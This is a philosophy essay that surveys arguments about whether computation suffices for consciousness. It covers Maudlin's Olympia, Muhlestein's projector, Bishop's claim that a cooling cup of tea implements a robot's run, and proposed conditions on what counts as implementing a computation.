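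Maudlin distinguishes abilities from experiences much as Bishop did in reply to Fletcher, but he doubts that computationalists can retreat to a claim about intelligence and leave consciousness aside. With the pieces of metal out of the way, Olympia solves a problem intelligently. When the pieces are moved a few centimetres to where they would jam the gears if the gears had to turn, Olympia solves the same problem by the same movements, but stupidly.

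### Projecting a brain onto itself

Chrisley's point about tests counts against Bishop's argument because the deletions remove something the robot does. Muhlestein found a way to remove the counterfactuals while leaving every test running. His example is Woody, a computer emulation of a friend's brain. When Woody receives the input for a certain smell, it answers that it is conscious and smells a lovely rose.

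The computer is an enormous grid of cells that follow the rules of John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is on or off. At every tick, it comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise goes off. A large enough grid can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. In Muhlestein's version, a cell that is on emits light, which its neighbours detect.

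He films the grid while Woody smells the rose. Then he resets it, supplies the same input and projects the film onto the grid, so that each cell receives its own recorded light. The random numbers come from a table he prepared in advance, so the second run is identical to the first. Every cell still detects light, applies the rules and switches its own lamp. But if the film shows a cell as on, its neighbours would now detect light even if the cell had gone off. If the input were a different smell, the pattern would soon become nonsense. Muhlestein asks why Woody should stop smelling the rose when every cell does what it did before.

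He then adds a device that compares the input with the original and switches the projector off if they differ. This restores the counterfactuals, so on the view he is criticising it should also restore the smell, even though the device never switches the projector off. It might even be enough for the experimenters to promise to turn the projector off before they changed the input, in which case Woody would be conscious to the degree that they kept their promises.

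One could object that the extra light is a real physical difference. Muhlestein replies that a slower clock or a brighter lamp is too, and no computationalist thinks those matter. He also turns the lamps down so that the total amount of light stays the same. His reply seems right, and it makes Woody a better case for Bishop's side than R2. Still, the projector removes less than it may seem to, because it can only add light. A cell that is dark in the film can still signal to its neighbours by coming on, and every cell remains ready to apply Conway's rules to whatever it detects.

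Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, ran a similar experiment on a simulated brain. They recorded each artificial neuron while the simulated subject received a visual stimulus, and then played the recordings back into the same neurons. In one case, the replay left the ongoing activity unchanged but made every alternative pattern impossible. So in a neural network too, the counterfactuals can change while the activity stays the same. The experiment can't show which of the two experience depends on, because nobody can find out whether the simulated subject felt anything with or without the replay.

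Muhlestein thinks a computationalist who accepts that Woody is conscious under the projector must also accept consciousness in Olympia's arm and in Putnam's rock, and he rejects computationalism to avoid this. *A new light on computation* (2012), a Conscious Entities blog post about the paper, suggests an intermediate position, that perhaps experience depends on successive states causing one another in an appropriate way. The projector doesn't interfere with that causation, because it only adds a second sufficient cause. On this view, Woody can still have experience without its counterfactuals, and this doesn't imply that rocks are conscious. According to the post, though, it is hard to say which ways are appropriate.

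One of Muhlestein's variations shows how this differs from looking only at the pattern. He switches some cells off and projects the film onto them, so that their neighbours still receive the right signals. The pattern of light is the same, but those cells no longer respond to anything. Someone who thinks causes matter can say that Woody's experience disappears as more cells are switched off in this way.

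### Counting only active causes

Barnes (1991) had already used causation against Maudlin, arguing in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. On the chosen run, Olympia's arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so its movements are not a computation on that input. On this view, the sufficiency claim doesn't imply that Olympia has a toothache, which removes the contradiction.

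Maudlin could point out that when the arm opens the latch over a full trough, the water holds up the float, which keeps the spare copy of Klara out of action. But the water would hold up the float just as well if the chain were missing, so this is a weak reason to call the water a cause of the arm's movements.

If Barnes is right, a computational theory of consciousness survives Olympia, but it must specify which causes are active on a given run, and a machine table doesn't contain that information. Maudlin might not object much, since he concludes that an acceptable theory must take account of causal structure as well as computational structure, and that the parts carrying out the computation should themselves support the counterfactuals. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call such a theory computational. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also thinks that Maudlin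 overlooks what machines actually do, and says he misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations.

In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), the later of his two proposals, Colin Klein accepts that Olympia computes but says that it is a different kind of computer from Klara. Turing described O-machines, which can get an answer from an "oracle" in a single step instead of working it out. Klein also counts as O-machines those that only reproduce a prearranged series of changes, even if they would behave like ordinary Turing machines on other inputs. A functionalist who thinks it matters how a machine computes could therefore attribute a toothache to Klara and not to Olympia. That functionalist would have to give up Maudlin's version of the sufficiency claim, on which any machine that runs the program has the experience.

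In the earlier proposal, *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) concedes more to Bishop. Klein argues that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. On this view, a system needs no spare machinery and can implement a program running on some inputs but not others. A robot could run the program for seeing red without being able to run it for seeing blue. A computationalist can then keep the supervenience thesis and agree that the branches R1 never takes make no difference to its experience. But the view depends heavily on its account of which changes count as computation, because the intrinsic properties of tea also change as it cools.

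Gary Bartlett (2012) argues in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* that Klein's attempt fails. He sees computationalists as facing a dilemma. Requiring a computing system to be sensitive to its input conflicts with the idea that experience depends on physical activity, but without that requirement, rocks and pails of water seem to compute whatever minds compute.

Barnes's condition suggests that there may be another option. We can require the input to play an active part in the run that actually happens, without requiring any particular machinery for runs that don't happen. R2 fails this condition, and so does Olympia on the chosen run, but Woody passes it even under the projector. The tea would also fail it, because the red square has no effect on the tea.

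### From the clockwork robot to the tea

Even if the deletions leave the robot's experience unchanged, they don't establish Bishop's conclusion about the tea. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop introduces R2 as a robot that gets its computational states from an open physical system through Putnam's mapping. The deletions produce a different machine, R1 with an unbranching program. This machine no longer responds to other inputs, but it still has instructions in its memory, and each step still reliably causes the next, whether or not somebody opens a window.

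A robot that ran on tea would need an extra device to detect the exact state of the tea at each moment and translate it into the next command for the motors or the voice. The device would need an entry for every state of the tea, so it would contain a complete list of what R1 did on its run. The tea would only determine which entry the device used next, and an ordinary clock could do that better.

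| | Responds to other inputs | Keeps to its series of states in a draught | Has a physical part that turns its states into the report "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R2 after the deletions | No | Yes | Yes |
| A robot run by tea | No | No | Yes, the translating device |
| The tea alone | No | No | No |

If the robot run by tea had R1's experiences, they would more likely come from the translating device than from the tea. But Bishop's conclusion is about tea without such a device, where the list exists only as somebody's mapping, or perhaps doesn't exist at all.

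The argument from deletions cannot cover these further changes. It is appealing because deleting branches that are never taken seems to change nothing that happens during the run, but replacing a processor with tea changes almost everything. Bishop would have to argue instead that the hardware doesn't matter, which helps only if the tea already has the robot's computational states.

Maudlin doesn't support this step. He rules out in advance a machine that is just a rock, with sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 as its first state and sitting there from 12:01 to 12:02 as its next. He requires physically meaningful states, and transitions that are physical activities. He also discusses a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff in which a brain's neurons are scattered across the universe, each with a cartridge that makes it fire on schedule. Neuron B fired because neuron A did in the original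 brain, but in the scattered one it would fire whatever A did. Maudlin therefore says that the neurons no longer have functional roles and don't form a pattern of activity in the relevant sense.

Maudlin uses Olympia to argue against the view that computation is enough for a mind, and says the argument leaves open whether a brain of silicon or water pipes could be conscious. He thinks the causal-role functionalist gives the better verdict on Olympia, because the idle machinery causes nothing and so makes no difference. A functionalist could give up the claim that unused branches matter and still deny that the tea has a toothache, since its states don't cause one another, or anything else, in the way that the states of someone with a toothache do.

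## Which conditions on implementation would rule the tea out?

The tea matches the robot's run only on the simple mapping account of implementation. This very permissive account requires a mapping under which physical states follow one another as the computational states do. According to *Computation in Context* (2024), the account is initially attractive because it relies on well-understood mathematics and fits many kinds of computational model, but it is widely considered untenable.

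A functionalist who wants to exclude the tea can add a condition, but it mustn't also exclude brains and robots, or give up too much of what made functionalism attractive. John Norton reports in the University of Pittsburgh's *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009) that Sprevak, in a talk that year, discussed seven responses to the problem and found two most promising. Both make computing depend on the people who use or interpret a system, so anyone who thinks that having a mind is an objective matter will want a condition that doesn't mention users.

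### Natural groups of states

One complaint about the tea is that its states are grouped arbitrarily. On the run with the brake off, 60.0°C and 59.7°C both count as q1, but they have nothing obvious in common that 59.9°C lacks. By contrast, all the positions of Turing's wheel that count as q1 point the same way. So a functionalist might require physical states with the same label to share a natural physical property.

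This condition would limit what some objects can implement. Chrisley considers a flip-flop, a device that switches between two states whenever it receives a pulse. If the pulses are all alike, it keeps returning to the same two states, and no unambiguous mapping could give it a third. Putnam would say its total state differs slightly each time, but those differences wouldn't count under this condition.

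Chalmers doesn't rely on naturalness because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule the tea out. If having a mind is an objective matter, the distinction has to be objective too. It is hard to draw even for ordinary computers, where the same item of data may be an electric charge in a chip at one moment and a magnetised patch on a disk at the next. These have little in common except their role in the computer.

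The condition also seems to threaten multiple realisability. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that for any physical state matched with a state of a machine table, another device could probably realise the table without that physical state. But a functionalist could apply the condition only within each system. An octopus's pains would then have to resemble one another physically, but they wouldn't have to resemble a human's. The condition would still be a problem for mixed systems, such as a brain in which chips had replaced half of the neurons.

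Requiring natural states also fails to rule out the tea if the robot keeps a running record in its memory, because the mapping then doesn't need the word "or". A narrow range of temperatures is a natural state. The mapping is still odd, because it pairs that range with the state of a computer that has billions of parts.

### Mappings that do the work

In the six-state example, the mapping already contains everything the tea is supposed to compute. Call the labelling L. Each of the tea's states occurs exactly once, so choosing the labels is the same as writing out a trace:

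trace = L(S1), L(S2), L(S3), L(S4), L(S5), L(S6)

If we replaced the tea with a queue of six people, the same labels would produce the same trace. The tea's mapping needs a new entry at every tick, while the mapping for Turing's wheel needs only three entries, one for each position, however long the wheel runs.

Requiring a short mapping would not rule the tea out. With the brake off, a short rule gives the tea's labels, because each label depends only on the remainder when the interval's number is divided by three. Even the robot's six billion entries have a shorter description, because a program generated them. Instead of consulting the list, someone could run the program on the recorded input to see which state it had reached. But then they would be running the robot's program and using the tea only to keep track of the step.

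Chrisley imagines claiming that a steel ball implements Mycin, an early expert system for diagnosing infections. To support the claim, he produces a description of the ball's states that takes up a thousand times as much disk space as Mycin. He could use this description to say how Mycin would answer any question, but he concludes that he, not the ball, would be implementing Mycin. At Sprevak's talk, Norton similarly suggested that the map from the rock to the computation would have to be as richly structured as a computer.

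Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require, can make this precise. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a LessWrong post, argues that all three examples in its title fail for reasons of computational complexity.

To choose chess moves with a cup of tea, somebody would need to encode each chess position in a starting state of the tea and decode a move from its final state. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, and nothing outside interferes, different starting states lead to different final states. So a code exists that labels each final state with a good move for the position it came from. This is more impressive than Bishop's mapping because it covers many inputs, but whoever writes the code has to find all the good moves without any help from the tea.

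Complexity theorists face the same issue when they compare the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other. If the translator could solve the first problem unaided, it could ignore the second, and the translation would reveal nothing about their relative difficulty. So they allow only translators they believe are too weak to do this, such as programs with very little working memory. A functionalist could likewise say that a system implements a computation only if the mapping between them is too weak to carry out the computation itself.

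Robots satisfy this condition. Reading a robot's memory requires comparing voltages with a threshold, not running its program. Even a robot that did all its computing on encrypted data would probably qualify, since decoding the data with the key takes much less work than running the program. Brains presumably qualify too, but nobody knows the mapping for a whole brain.

The condition is limited in a way that matters for Bishop's argument, because complexity theory mostly deals with infinite families of questions rather than single ones. Finding a good chess move in any position is hard, but a program can easily give the answer for one particular position if it already contains that answer. A robot's run on one known input is like that single position. To argue that the tea's mapping does too much of the computation, a functionalist has to consider what the mapping would need to do for other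 inputs, and Bishop denies that other inputs matter to experience.

One reader of *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects that the mapping, once made, is inert, and that the activity it interprets is in the rock. A printed mapping doesn't think, but the tea does the same thing whichever mapping somebody prints, so its activity gives us no reason to credit it with the robot's thoughts in particular.

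### Mechanisms with a function

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that a mapping alone cannot make something a computer. On his mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain variables according to a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* treats mechanism and functionalism as the most important conceptions of computational explanation in cognitive science. In *Computational implementation*, Ritchie and Piccinini (2018) start from the ordinary judgement that digital computers compute, minds perhaps do, and rocks don't.

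Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* discusses three elements of the account: rules, medium-independence and teleological functions. The rule has to cover every input of the right kind, not only the inputs that occur on one run. Medium-independence means that the rule concerns differences such as high and low, whatever material carries them. Digestion isn't computation, because it depends on particular chemicals. A thing's teleological function is what it is for, as a heart is for pumping blood.

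Something with a function can fail to perform it. A calculator that shows 55 for 7 × 8 has gone wrong because its function is to multiply. The tea in the six-state example cannot go wrong, because somebody wrote the labels to fit whatever it did. Using a cup of tea as a timer, by waiting for it to cool, might give it the function of measuring time, but not of running a robot's program.

Brains and robots satisfy the condition, since brains help organisms to survive and engineers build robots for a purpose. The condition's drawback depends on where functions come from. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning striking a swamp might by chance produce an exact physical duplicate of him. If functions come from evolution or design, nothing in this Swampman's head would have one, because he would have no history. A computational functionalist who accepted the condition would then have to say that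 Swampman felt nothing, even if he did exactly what Davidson did. That conclusion conflicts with Maudlin's supervenience thesis.

Piccinini avoids this by tying a thing's function to what it contributes to organisms' goals, such as survival, whatever its history. But whether a mechanism makes such a contribution may depend on its surroundings. That is acceptable for a calculator, but it would be strange if having a headache depended on surroundings in the same way.

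The function requirement also does little to exclude the tea. If an engineer declared that the tea's function was to run the robot's program, the tea would perform that function very badly because it isn't organised to follow the program's rules. A functionalist can make that objection without mentioning the tea's function.

### Matching the parts

Jack Copeland proposed in 1996 that only "honest" mappings should count, meaning those that are not written after the event and that get the counterfactuals right. Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, argues that a wall can satisfy both conditions. He treats the surface of an ordinary object as where input arrives and its interior as where the automaton's states are. He then labels the interior's successive states by applying the automaton's table to the inputs, without first recording what a real computer does.

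If we did this to the tea, we could label its surface "brake on" during one interval and "brake off" during the next. A functionalist can object that these labels only name whatever the surface was doing and don't give anyone a brake they could use. Scheutz concludes more broadly that no account of implementation will succeed if it only correlates physical states with abstract ones.

Another condition is that the parts of the object must correspond to the parts of the computation. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata require this, which excludes the tea. But Chalmers worries that giving each component its own region of space may be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move data to wherever there is room. To exclude the enormous system of paper strips as well, he suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the parts to be causally relevant,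 though he says it isn't obvious how to state either requirement precisely.

Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* uses a weighing scale to show that even a small system can satisfy the requirement trivially. Three weights of 1, 2 and 4 grams each have their own place on the scale. Each weight represents one binary digit, so the pointer can show any whole number from 0 to 7.

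| Pointer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | not prime | not prime | prime | prime | not prime | prime | not prime | prime |

The weights are in separate places, and the pointer goes to the correct label whichever weights we put on the scale. So the scale seems to test for prime numbers, although it only adds. We can also decide for each weight whether its presence means 1 or 0. Mallah notes that with more weights and a suitable choice of these meanings, an empty scale would "compute" that 17 is prime.

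Mallah thinks the problem is that the pointer carries too much information. When it shows 5, it reveals exactly which weights are on the scale, and the mapping uses this to work out the answer. A lamp on a real prime-tester would reveal only whether the number was prime. Mallah therefore proposes two rules:

- The physical state that carries a component's value must not reveal the earlier values that determined it, except as far as the value itself does.
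- It must not reveal the present values of the other components.

Turing's wheel satisfies the first rule. If it is in position q1, it may have stayed there with the brake on or come from q3 with the brake off, and its position doesn't show which. The tea fails the rule on the run with the brake on for the first tick only. S2 and S5 both count as q1, but S2 comes after q1 and S5 comes after q3, so anyone who knows the tea's temperature can tell which happened. Without a brake, the rule doesn't rule the tea out, because q1 always comes from q3. Mallah accepts that a steadily advancing clock implements a simple two-state oscillator, and considers this harmless because it can't contribute to a complex computation.

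Real computers also carry traces of their past, since a chip may be slightly warmer after one calculation than after another. Mallah deals with this by grouping the values of a physical variable into ranges and ignoring differences within each range. But the ranges can't overlap or interleave arbitrarily, so his account brings back a modest naturalness requirement.

Mallah's rules also rely on what a system would do in other states, so he has to answer Bishop's argument about deleting unused branches. He imagines removing a brain piece by piece while, by extraordinary luck, the remaining part keeps receiving the signals that the missing pieces would have sent. What remains works exactly as before, but by the end almost nothing is left to be conscious, so experience can fade without the person noticing. This weakens Bishop's objection to fading, but the cases differ somewhat because Mallah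 removes parts that were active, whereas Bishop's robot loses only instructions it wasn't going to use.

In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller instead asks when two physical states should count as the same computational state. His example, a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents, comes from a 2009 argument by Godfrey-Smith. The machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and needs only three states.

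| Money in the machine | Insert 5 cents | Insert 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Holds 5 cents | Holds 10 cents |
| 5 cents | Holds 10 cents | Gives a Coke, now empty |
| 10 cents | Gives a Coke, now empty | Gives a Coke and 5 cents, now empty |

Godfrey-Smith replaces the machinery with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped into the bucket puts the water into a new state, and the ripples disturb the air above it in a unique way. A transducer, a device that converts one kind of signal into another, turns each disturbance into a Coke, a Coke with change, or nothing. The transducer has to distinguish 14 possible disturbances after three coins and more than two million after 20.

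Schiller requires states with the same label to be interchangeable. An empty vending machine behaves the same way from then on whether it received 5 cents and then 10 or 10 cents and then 5. If we swapped the corresponding states of the water, the ripples would change and somebody would have to adjust the transducer. The tea also fails this requirement. S1 and S5 both count as q1 on the run with the brake on for the first tick, but if the tea started at S5, it would go to S6, which counts as q2, even though the brake should have kept it at q1.

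Strict versions of these conditions may exclude brains. A person can feel the same kind of pain at 8 and at 80, but an 80-year-old's brain might not work if we returned one part of it to its state at age 8. A functionalist could apply the conditions over shorter periods, but would then have to explain which changes count as ageing and which as a change of program.

The more closely the parts have to match, the fewer materials can realise a mind. Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that some facts about timing in the brain are functionally relevant, including how long processes take and which happen together. Classical functionalists tend to ignore time, much as we say the same word processor runs on two computers even if one is slower. If timing matters, a silicon duplicate has to resemble a brain more closely than they supposed. Timing alone wouldn't exclude the tea, though, because we can divide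 its cooling into intervals of any length.

### Inputs and outputs

The tea has no camera and no voice, so it fails any condition that requires the robot's inputs and outputs. To support his claim about objects that do have the right inputs and outputs, Putnam imagined one that receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07, as some automaton would. The object's interior goes through states that never repeat, so we can label them with the automaton's states as before. This is why he thought functionalism would imply behaviourism.

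Chrisley replies that this makes two very different systems equivalent. One is a program that calculates a spacecraft's trajectory and is run on three sets of data. The other is a table containing only those three sets and their answers. Both give the same three answers, but only the program could handle a fourth set.

He argues that we should fix in advance what counts as an input or output. If the output is a character on a video display, his office wall doesn't implement any automaton with that output, because changes in the wall don't affect the display. If we can choose the outputs afterwards, the wall can produce any output we like, but we can't predict what form that output will take. Chrisley calls this connection with the surroundings embeddedness. Requiring it excludes the tea, which a red square doesn't affect, and Scheutz's labelled surfaces.

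Requiring embeddedness doesn't exclude the bucket. Godfrey-Smith argues that, with a suitable transducer, any sufficiently complex object could behave like an intelligent agent. In his *Online Papers*, he describes arguments of this kind as claiming that functional descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour.

Block described a purer case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that matches everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster. Even with only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, there would be more possible conversations after 27 turns than atoms in the known universe.

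Block's machine has the right inputs, outputs and counterfactuals in conversations of up to an hour. Chalmers suspects that a big enough table would implement every automaton with the same behaviour. Such a table is finite and would eventually run out, but this wouldn't by itself distinguish it from a person, since human lives are finite too.

The bucket's transducer is also a table of this kind, and the water only helps determine which entry is used. To compare the conditions, suppose somebody enlarges both tables until the bucket and Block's machine behave like a particular robot.

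| Condition for implementing the robot's program | Tea | Bucket with transducer | Block's machine | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural groups of states | If the program keeps a record | If the program keeps a record | If the program keeps a record | Yes |
| Mapping too weak to run the program | Only if one run is enough | No | No | Yes |
| Function of computing something | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
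| Matching parts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Right inputs and outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If consciousness required a continuous exchange of inputs and outputs with the surroundings, dreamers wouldn't be conscious. A dreamer may see a red square when nothing in the room is red, and hardly moves. A functionalist can instead require only the capacity for such an exchange, which dreamers have, since an alarm clock would wake them. This weaker condition also covers people whose paralysis is temporary.

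Requiring input from sense organs such as eyes would rule out the tea, but it would also rule out someone who has permanently lost every nerve connection between the brain and the rest of the body. If we draw the boundary at the visual cortex, as Chalmers would, the functionalist has to say which physical events can count as inputs there. If only nerve signals can, robots are excluded. If anything that plays the same role can, a patch of the tea's surface might count as its visual cortex, unless the rest of the tea has to respond to it as the rest of a brain would. To exclude the tea in this case, the functionalist has to rely on how the parts work together, not just on the tea's lack of eyes.

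## Is what a system computes a fact about the system or about its observer?

Conditions on implementation are meant to pick out the correct mappings, which they can do only if a system's own organisation settles which mappings are correct. Searle and Bishop deny that it does. They think an object has computational states only under somebody's interpretation. If they are right, a computer's mapping is no more correct than the tea's, so nobody can dismiss the tea's mapping as incorrect.

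Searle's version of the claim is that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. When Bishop presented the tea argument at a conference in Laval in 2006, an audience member objected that a genuine computer has its computational states intrinsically. Bishop replied in the 2009 paper with the example of a single logic gate.

### One gate, two functions

The gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The first three columns show its physical behaviour, and the last two show what it means under opposite conventions, with T for true and F for false.

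| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts means true | If 0 volts means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T → T | F, F → F |

Under the first convention, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. Under the second, the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. Bishop concludes that what the gate computes depends on the observer's mapping, and that the same must be true of any machine built from gates.

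He is right that nothing in the gate makes 5 volts mean true. But the two descriptions label the same causal structure, and anyone using either would predict the same voltages. A functionalist who follows Lewis can remove the difference with a Ramsey sentence, which replaces the names of states with variables. Both descriptions then become the same sentence: there are two values, x and y, such that the output is x when both inputs are x, and y otherwise. If pain is whatever state plays a certain role, it doesn't matter whether an engineer writes that state as 0 or 1.

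The example also doesn't show that any structure can be found in any object. There are 16 possible functions from two true-or-false inputs to one true-or-false output. We can find only two of them in the gate if the same convention applies to every wire, and only eight if each wire can have its own. XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, is never among them. The gate gives one output for one combination of inputs and the other output for three, while XOR gives each output for two, and renaming the values can't change that. The six states of tea, by contrast, fitted all 729 possible lists of labels.

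Bishop concedes in a footnote that the number of functions we can consistently assign to a system falls as the system becomes more complex. He adds that its function will still depend on which voltages we count as true. But that claim is much weaker than the one required for the argument about the cup of tea.

He also argues that the same program could play chess against a person or control a strip of coloured lights in an art exhibition, with the piece on each square setting the colour of one light. The program's purpose depends on the people using it, but its internal states cause one another in the same way in both cases.

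### Two minds in one circuit

Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* gives a stronger example, a gate that distinguishes low (under 2.5 volts), medium (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5) voltages. The gate gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
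| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND on the first reading and OR on the second. This time the readings differ in more than the names they give the voltages, because they group medium voltages differently. Both readings cover every input, hold reliably and group neighbouring voltages together, so both meet Chalmers's conditions.

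Shagrir describes a second gate that computes AND on both readings but can be in two different states at once. With 3 volts on each input, it outputs 3 volts, which is 0, 0 → 0 on one reading and 1, 1 → 1 on the other. A row of four gates that alternates the two kinds, starting with the second, computes AND four times on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other.

Shagrir thinks that circuits of any size could work like this. If some automaton is enough for a mind, somebody could build a system that implements both it and another automaton of equal complexity, which might also be enough for a mind. One circuit could even run the same automaton twice, with one mind seeing a red ball and the other a blue one. Shagrir has no proof of this, partly because nobody knows which automaton would be enough for a mind.

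Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, and gives the example of a computer running two AI programs. In Shagrir's circuit, however, the two minds would share every voltage. If the robot's voice responded only to high voltages, it might report the red ball, and the mind that saw blue would have no way to report what it saw. Shagrir thinks such extra minds would be deluded and have no effects, and takes this as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for a mind.

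A functionalist could count only the most detailed automaton a system implements, which here has three values. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because it would imply that people have no minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. The functionalist could reply that such people implement a more detailed automaton, which is also enough for a mind.

The result makes it awkward to count minds, but it doesn't make computation relative to an observer. The system implements both automata whether or not anyone observes it, and nobody has to choose between them. The result also doesn't support the claim that a cup of tea could be conscious. Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that very few physical systems implement a complex combinatorial-state automaton, and someone would have to design the gates for a second mind.

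### Percy's trilemma

To say what a physical system computes, we have to decide where the system ends, which of its features are inputs and outputs, and what their values mean. In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, Percy (2024) argues that people usually make all three decisions arbitrarily.

The meanings of outputs are the easiest to vary. The outputs 1, 0, 0 stand for a hundred in decimal and four in binary. An observer can also choose which outputs to read. Percy describes a device with two inputs and two outputs, where output A is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and output B is 1 when both are. Somebody who reads only A has an XOR gate, somebody who reads only B has an AND gate, and somebody who reads both has a machine that adds the two inputs. The boundary of the computer can vary too. If a laptop displays a sum and a robot reads the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user, then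 for that user the computer is the laptop and the robot together.

Percy thinks a theory of consciousness based on causal structure can ignore the choice of meanings and accept that the adding device computes all three functions. Minds would then be everywhere only if the causal structure they need were common, and Percy considers that an open question. A billion grains of sand can form a vast number of patterns, but they barely affect one another if nothing disturbs them. So Percy, unlike Hinckfuss with the pail of water, doesn't assume that a large enough object must contain the right computation somewhere.

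The boundary of the system is harder to settle, because physical influences don't stop at the skull. If we can draw it anywhere, then a person is one conscious system, the person and a cup of tea are another, and the person, the cup and the table are a third. This would create far more minds than most people would accept, though it wouldn't give the tea a mind of its own.

The trilemma is that every way of settling these choices weakens one of the claims that make computational theories attractive:

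- The computation makes a causal difference.
- Any suitable material can carry it out.
- Only some things are conscious.

Quantum entanglement might give a system a sharp physical boundary, but an ordinary computer that simulated the entanglement would lack that boundary, so what the system is made of would matter. Counting every boundary means giving up the third claim. Integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's parts act as a whole, counts only the most integrated of several overlapping systems. Percy objects that being the most integrated adds no causal power, and that the theory implies that even a single XOR gate is slightly conscious.

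Users can make these choices for a laptop, but Percy points out that observers can't make them for consciousness. An observer would have to be conscious already, and if the observer's consciousness were computational, it would need a further observer, and so on without end. If observers could make these choices, I could also make you unconscious by interpreting your brain differently.

### Accepting the observer

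In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer accepts that computation depends on an observer and uses the simple mapping account, which most functionalists reject. Schweizer takes no position on whether every object implements every computation, but thinks that two interpretations of one object are enough to show that neither is the real one. Schweizer compares computing something to being a table. Whether an object meets the criteria for a table is an objective fact, but the criteria come from human practices.

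That inference seems too quick. Shagrir's gate has two computational descriptions, and both are true of it.

Schweizer also raises two objections to Chalmers's conditions. The first is that someone who works out 2 + 1 with pencil and paper, by following the instructions for a Turing machine, has carried out the computation even though no line of the working causes the next. Chalmers could reply that the person is part of the system, and that reading one line causes them to write the next. The second objection is that no device satisfies all of a program's counterfactuals. A six-digit calculator can't add a million and a million. If we say it adds anyway, it is hard to see how many sums a device must get right, or why one is not enough.

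Chalmers defines implementation for finite automata, and a calculator can satisfy every entry in the transition table of an automaton that adds six-digit numbers. The calculator's limited memory would be a problem if it had to implement a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory.

Schweizer would give up computational sufficiency, and notes that chemistry, biology and geology have no comparable thesis. Computation could still help to explain the brain. Mapping a program onto the brain would be valuable if the mapping fit what neuroscientists know about how the brain works causally and predicted new behaviour, even if the program could also be mapped, uselessly, onto a bucket of water. Schweizer's reply to the bucket example is "Yes, and so what?" That is a reasonable position for a scientist who wants to explain thinking, but someone who holds that running a program is enough for phenomenal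 consciousness can't adopt it without conceding Bishop's conclusion.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation requires an observer, and that computational functionalists mistake a description of a physical process for the process itself. A circuit can settle into stable voltages on its own, but in his view only a "mapmaker", a conscious agent with concepts, can treat those voltages as symbols from a finite alphabet. For example, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has counted both voltages as the same symbol. Since Lerchner thinks concepts come from experience, he concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it.

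*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* gives the most detailed reply, which separates naming states from grouping them. Only a grouping can be wrong about a circuit, because it predicts what will happen when somebody changes a voltage. Suppose Bishop's gate treats anything above 2.5 volts as it treats 5 volts, and an engineer wrongly draws the line at 4. The engineer will group 3 volts with 0 and predict an output of 0 when both inputs are at 3, but the actual output will be 5 volts. By the same reasoning, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference to the computation, because the next gate responds in the same way to both. Ryota Kanai, one of the paper's two authors, sums this up as "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not," a slogan that Bishop and Nasuto quote.

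Scientists still have to decide where the system ends and which changes to test, although experiments can show that they chose badly. The paper holds that once they have made these choices, the system's responses determine how finely to divide its states. One possible rule is to choose the division that makes the effects of each change most predictable. The paper concedes that different rules can favour different divisions of the same system, so mechanists have reduced the observer's role without eliminating it.

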